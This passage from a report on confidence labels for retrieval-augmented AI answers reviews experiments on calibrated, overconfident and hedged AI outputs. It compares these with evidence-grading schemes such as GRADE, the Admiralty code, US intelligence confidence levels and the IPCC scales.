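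Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between formats disappeared, and correctness had by far the largest effect on trust. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high level of confidence and by 0.41 after a low one. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may therefore be preferable. However, they measured impressions of a single screenshot, and participants did not have to act on the answer. Overly cautious labels also have a drawback when people have to make decisions.

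### Percentages that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants made a first guess, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. These percentages represented the probability of being correct and were not based on sources.

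After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. Most thought the stated confidence was about right.

The error affected their decisions on the next 30 photographs. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points over their first guesses. The overconfident AI raised it by only 7.2 points, because people followed it too often when it was wrong. The underconfident AI raised it by 6.5 points, because people rejected it too often when it was right. This experiment does measure appropriate reliance, and it suggests that overly cautious labels can do as much harm as overly generous ones.

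In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave feedback on every practice photograph. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. With the overconfident AI, the rate at which people wrongly followed it fell from 41% to 32%, but the rate at which they wrongly rejected it rose from 73% to 80%. Their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 without the warning.

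People had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages, although it was right as often as before. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A vendor that adds a general warning to its labels could likewise lead readers to discard good answers along with the label.

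### Learning what a label is worth

People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they soon find out whether each answer was right. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI was right about which color of dot was most common. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. They got feedback after every judgment. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence scores followed one of four patterns:

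| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, first 10 | Correct judgments, last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

These judgments directly test appropriate reliance. In the group whose AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end, while they accepted 92% of its right ones. Participants had much more difficulty with the reversed scores. In that group, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 judgments, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Some retrieval scores also rank answers backwards in particular collections, as with the Qwen2 retriever in an earlier section, and users may never discover this by themselves.

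The other three groups had an unusually easy task, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 by the paper's figures. Many of the source signals in earlier sections had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.7. A user would need far more experience to learn how much to trust such a weak signal. Users of a RAG system also rarely get immediate feedback. For example, a bank customer might discover a wrong fee on the next statement, or not at all.

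### Hedges and the decision to check

A warning can improve decisions even if it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them correct. In two groups, half of the answers included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they weren't based on sources or on a probability that the answer was correct.

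People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the search engine less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw none. According to a follow-up analysis, they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so participants couldn't use them to tell which answers to reject. The hedges probably helped by making people look further, since participants could follow the answer's links or use any other resource.

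General hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A sentence such as "few documents support this answer" is closer to a general hedge than to "I'm not sure", so a designer can't assume it would work as well as the latter.

Spatharioti and colleagues ran an experiment in which they highlighted uncertain parts of AI search answers. Kim and colleagues also cite this experiment as one of the studies that support showing uncertainty, especially when the estimates are well calibrated.

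A Low label, like a warning, should lead the reader to check the answer. In the invented system from the second section, with current documents, 477 of 580 High answers and 213 of 420 Low ones are right. A reader who accepts everything makes the right decision 690 times in 1,000. One who accepts the High answers and rejects the Low ones does so only 684 times, because slightly more than half of the Low answers are right. But a reader who accepts the High answers and checks the Low ones gets the right answer 897 times, if every check finds it. The label helps here only if the reader uses it to decide which answers to check.

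### One score, many scores or none

Some confidence displays reduce checking instead. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions of the same kind, with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were right. The first group saw no confidence information. The second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. The fourth saw red shading on the words about which the model was less certain. All the scores came from the model's own estimates or token probabilities, not from sources.

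| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shading of uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading significantly raised overall agreement with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%. But acceptance rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so people relied on the model more without getting better at judging when to rely on it. With the single score, which most resembles a label such as High or Low, people accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones than with no score, so the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was the smallest of the four conditions. How well people told right answers from wrong ones did not differ to a statistically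 significant degree between displays, so the results don't prove that a single score does harm, but none of the three displays showed a benefit. Participants' accuracy ranged from 61.7% with the single score to 65.7% with no uncertainty information, and these differences were not significant either.

People shown the diagram of arguments checked answers less often. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information. Yet people in this group were less sure of their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25).

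The poor results may be due to the scores as much as to the displays, since a display can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the scores don't distinguish them. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary scores without selecting for quality, and they note that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

### Words, numbers or reasons

People can read a word such as "High" at a glance, and earlier examples showed that dividing a good score into three levels preserves most of its ranking of answers. Words also avoid false precision, because a vendor with a few hundred graded answers can estimate how often answers with each of three labels are right, but not whether answers marked 83% are right more often than those marked 81%. Users should also find it easier to learn three accuracy rates than the accuracy of every score on a percentage scale, though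 none of these experiments tested that.

The weakness of words is that readers have to supply the rate themselves. Warren and colleagues cite research showing large differences in what people understand by "very confident". A number would settle this, and it would help readers decide what to check. If a check takes time $c$ and an undetected error costs time $L$, checking is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the answer is right satisfies

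$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If checking an answer takes five minutes and an error loses the reader an hour, the reader can skip the check when the answer is more than about 92% likely to be correct. If an error loses an eight-hour working day, the threshold is about 99%. If answers labeled High are correct 83% of the time, both readers should check every answer. A calibrated percentage would let the reader who risks an hour skip the check on answers above 92%.

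This argument applies only to numbers that someone has checked against graded answers. Some people read any percentage as the probability that an answer is right, and most participants in the photograph experiment failed to notice when the percentage was ten points off. People may read a percentage computed from the match between question and sources, such as Law Cyborg's, in the same way, although no published evidence supports that reading. Until a vendor has measured how often its answers are right, a verbal label is more honest than a percentage, particularly if it describes the sources, such as "close match" or "one source found".

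The advantage of reasons is that they can show the reader what to check. "The only source is a fee list from last year" is more useful to a bank customer than "Medium" or "70%". The interviewees wanted this kind of information, and it would reveal some misapplied sources that a score would not. But the diagram of the model's own arguments suggests that readers can accept a detailed explanation instead of using it to check the answer. A short fact about a source, such as its date, might have a different effect because it gives the reader something specific to verify.

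A designer could combine a word, a measured rate and a fact about the source, for example "High: 82 of 100 checked answers with this label were right. Source last updated in March 2025." None of these experiments tested such a label. The experiments that explained a label in terms of sources measured only people's impressions, and those that measured decisions used percentages, hedges or the model's own scores. Researchers could show the same answers to several groups, giving some groups the word, some the rate and some the source fact. They would then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts and how many it checks.

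## Evidence grades in medicine, intelligence and climate science

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and reviewers of medical research were grading conclusions by the evidence behind them long before RAG systems existed. Their grades use much the same words as automatic labels and are based on similar things, such as the number and quality of sources and whether they agree. Researchers have tested whether some of these grades predict what later evidence shows, and whether readers understand them.

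### How GRADE works

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, uses a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain how reviewers apply it. They give each outcome of a treatment its own grade: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials normally starts at High and evidence from observational studies at Low. Reviewers then lower the grade, by one or two levels at a time, for any of five problems:

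- risk of bias, for example because many participants dropped out
- inconsistency, when the studies disagree for no clear reason
- indirectness, when the studies tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, when there are too few data to rule out a very different effect
- publication bias, when unfavorable results have probably gone unpublished

They can also raise a grade, mainly for studies that were not randomized. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence* lists three reasons to do so: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining biases that would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

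Schünemann and colleagues describe a review of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots came from nine trials with 2,637 people and was graded High. The evidence on clots in surface veins was graded Moderate because it could not rule out a small increase in risk. The evidence on swelling was graded Low because the measurement of swelling was neither validated nor blinded. These reasons appear in the notes to the table of results.

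Inventive AI's score also starts at High, but it drops for reasons such as missing references. Each of the five problems that lower a GRADE rating, by contrast, is a way the conclusion itself could be wrong. One of the five, indirectness, covers one kind of misapplied source. If a parent asks about a small child and all the trials were in adults, reviewers can lower the grade even though the trials are sound and on topic. High grades are also rare, making up 7% of about 60,000 gradings from 15 years of Cochrane reviews.

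A GRADE rating is a stronger claim than most provenance labels. A "high" rating means that reviewers are "very confident that the true effect lies close to" the estimate, according to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. This is a claim about the true effect, so one can ask how often it holds.

### Whether GRADE predicts stable results

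The true effect of a treatment is rarely known, so Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested whether an estimate stays much the same as new studies appear. Stability is an imperfect substitute for truth, because a stable estimate can still be wrong if every trial of a drug shares the same flaw.

Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015) first measured what people expect of each grade. In *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, they asked 244 people who write or use medical reviews for the minimum chance, at each grade, that a result would not change substantially. The average answers were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low; the survey fixed very low at zero. Writers and users gave similar numbers, so users understood the grades roughly as the writers meant them.

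Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded High, each with more than eight trials. They made 160 partial sets from these by keeping only the earliest studies, such as the first four or six. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the sets, two to a set, without knowing the final result. An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and had the same statistical significance. The definition of "similar" is a matter of choice, so the researchers used three.

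Of the 17 sets graded High, 71% or 76% were stable, depending on the definition, compared with an expected 86% or more. Of the 24 with the lowest grade, 54% were stable under the strictest definition, although people expected at most a third. Only the moderate grade matched expectations under all three definitions. Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated the C index, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome. It was 0.56 to 0.58, close to the AUROC of 0.57 for using the gap in retrieval scores to predict correct answers to logical questions. The two reviewers of a set often disagreed, with a reliability of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement.

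The shortfall in the High grade is uncertain. If 12 of 17 High estimates were stable, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 87%, which just includes the expected 86%. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers replaced the expected rates with the most favorable values in each range, and calibration became satisfactory under two of the three definitions. The C index could not improve, because the order of the grades stayed the same.

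The design probably also made GRADE look worse at ranking than it is. All 50 bodies of evidence ended up High, so the sets with low grades were early stages of research that later turned out well. Ordinary low-grade evidence includes badly run trials that nobody followed up with better ones. The design also created a bias in the other direction, because the final estimate includes the early studies. Larger sets therefore had to resemble the final result more closely, and they tend to get higher grades.

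Later work used real updates of reviews. Researchers compared 150 Cochrane reviews with versions updated between 2016 and 2021, and checked whether the main result kept its direction and level of statistical significance:

| Original grade | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 (76%) |
| Low | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75%) |

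These counts give an AUROC of 0.60. Merging the three lower grades into one reduces it only to 0.59, so almost all of the information is in whether the grade was High. High did better than in the earlier test, but the standard was easier, since an estimate could change considerably in size without changing direction or significance. A lower grade was a weak warning, because about three quarters of the unchanged results (86 of 113) had one.

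The lower grades look more informative by another measure. In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues also studied 150 pairs of original and updated Cochrane analyses. They treated an estimate as potentially true if the update moved it by no more than a set margin. With a 10% margin, the probability that an estimate was potentially true fell by about 20% with each step down in grade. With a 5% margin, the steady decline was less clear, though 53% of High estimates stayed within the margin, compared with 25% of all the others together.

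Grades can also change in an update. In *Comparison of Changes in High-Quality vs Low-Quality Evidence*, by Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, the odds of a change were 2.1 times as high for low and very low grades as for moderate and high grades. The study found no systematic difference in effect sizes between upgraded and downgraded evidence, but the interval for downgraded evidence was so wide that the study could have missed a large difference.

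### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long graded single reports as well as conclusions. British naval intelligence developed the best-known system, the "Admiralty code", during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. A letter rates the source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information's credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that reliability or credibility, respectively, cannot be judged. A report coded A3 comes from a completely reliable source but is only possibly true.

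The Admiralty code rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information, while many provenance labels mix the two. A bank's own website might deserve an A for reliability as a source of its fees, while a listed fee that conflicts with a newer price list might get a 5 for credibility. Averaging the two ratings would hide the conflict. The top credibility rating also requires confirmation from an independent source, so three reprints of one wire story would not qualify.

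But people have trouble judging the two ratings separately. They mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and they seem to use the source's reliability as a clue to whether the information is true. If so, the number often adds little information beyond the letter.

People also interpret the code inconsistently. In an experiment in the 1970s, US Army captains chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given reports with different codes, and later assigned a probability to each code. In a third of the cases, the probabilities contradicted the choice or did not settle it. More recently, 74 Canadian and British analysts judged the same coded information twice. They were less consistent when one rating was high and the other low, as in A5 or E1, which is when having two ratings should help most. These findings concern how people use the code and do not show how often information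 rated A1 turns out to be true.

### Confidence and likelihood in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies apply a similar separation to their conclusions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. Likelihood terms have numerical ranges ("likely" means 55% to 80%), but confidence levels do not. Confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

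After 10,000 coin tosses with about half heads, one can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, but a prediction of heads will still be wrong half the time. A reader who takes "high confidence" to mean "probably true" would wrongly expect the prediction to be right. A RAG answer labeled High is ambiguous in the same way, because the label could describe either the strength of the evidence or the probability that the answer is correct.

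But the two are not fully independent. Suppose an analyst is unsure of a probability and considers a range of values with an average of $\mu$. The standard deviation of that range has an upper limit:

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With an average of 50% the limit is 0.5, but with an average of 97% it is only 0.17, because there is little room above 97% and more than a few low values would pull the average down. An analyst who has little idea how probable an event is can therefore hardly call it almost certain. NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper that uses information up to April 2019, gives a fictional example. It is plausible to say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will.

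The paper is unusually critical of the agencies' own practice. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, had stated confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required analysts to express uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007, but it did not define the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low. All gave most weight to the quality of sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception, so the same word could mean different things at different agencies. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products.

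Senior officials complained that seeing a likelihood and a confidence level together confused them, which led to the rule that the two must appear in separate sentences. According to NIU, the rule did not end the confusion. The current directive, as amended in 2022, still doesn't define the three confidence levels. NIU also found that repeated revisions had not shown that confidence levels "provide accurate insight into the uncertainty" of judgments. It set out four options: better guidance, a more rigorous concept, a replacement or no change.

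Experiments support the complaint. When intelligence experts and other people translated statements into numbers, the confidence term shifted their estimate of the probability more than it changed the width of the range around it. "Low confidence" should mainly widen the range, because it means that the true probability could be well above or below the estimate, but readers apparently took it partly as a sign that the event was less probable. Duke (2023) also warns in *Probability and confidence* that decision-makers may misinterpret how probability and confidence relate.

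Likelihood terms are hard to interpret consistently, even on their own. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the non-experts gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when they stated their best estimate and their upper and lower limits at different times. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a fictional intelligence assessment that used NATO's likelihood scale. Their interpretations matched the scale better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone.

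Numerical confidence levels also make it possible to test how well people assign them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested about 2,000 national security officials and found them overconfident, as most people are, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Scoring or training the use of "moderate confidence" in the same way would require first deciding how often such judgments should be right.

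### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. It is lower when there are many studies that contradict one another, or only a few studies that agree. A retrieval system that counts passages without checking whether they agree has no equivalent of the agreement rating.

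The IPCC uses likelihood terms only for findings to which it can attach a probability, for example from measurements, models or expert judgment. It advises against reading its confidence terms as probabilities. In its 2007 report, however, "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, and "high confidence" meant about 8 in 10. In 2010 the IPCC dropped those numbers but kept the words, so a reader who learned the old scale could easily misread a newer report.

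The likelihood terms also differ from those of US intelligence:

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a probability of 85% "very likely", while climate scientists call it only "likely". The IPCC often gives a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that such vocabularies vary greatly between organizations and that few had been tested. They propose basing the vocabularies on evidence of how people use the words.

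David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and state the probability they thought each one conveyed. People tended to place the IPCC's terms closer to 50% than the IPCC does, reading "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Putting the numerical range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meaning, which suggests that a key on a separate page works less well.

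### What carries over to automatic labels

GRADE's AUROC of about 0.6 comes from trained people who read the studies and followed published criteria. Software that compares vectors or counts passages might still do better, because it has a different outcome to predict. GRADE ratings predict whether an estimate will hold up, and a new trial can change an estimate for reasons nobody could have seen in the earlier trials. An answer about a bank's fee is already right or wrong, and the retrieved page often settles which. The passage-utility predictor described earlier reached a much higher AUROC on its own test questions, though only after training on graded answers.

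Reviewers' judgments about indirectness and bias are harder to reproduce in a retrieval system. If a system labels an answer "High" without assessing either, a doctor who knows the term from Cochrane reviews may assume that someone has assessed both.

Two reviewers often give the same evidence different grades, but software with a fixed formula always gives the same passages the same label. That makes its accuracy easier to measure, although the formula also repeats any mistake in every similar case. This consistency doesn't help a user who switches products. Mobile Locker and Paxton AI base "High" on different things, so experience with one label is a poor guide to the other, much as with the intelligence agencies' "moderate".

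The Cochrane updates suggest that designers should check whether a label with several levels distinguishes only the top level from the rest. If Medium and Low answers are right about equally often, two levels would give users as much information and be harder to misread. In that case, Medium should not look like a milder form of High.

Designers can also run the test much sooner. Researchers in medicine had to wait years for new trials or reconstruct the earlier evidence from old ones, and an intelligence judgment may never be settled. For many RAG questions, such as those about fees, deadlines or the text of a statute, a grader with access to current sources can find the right answer the same day.
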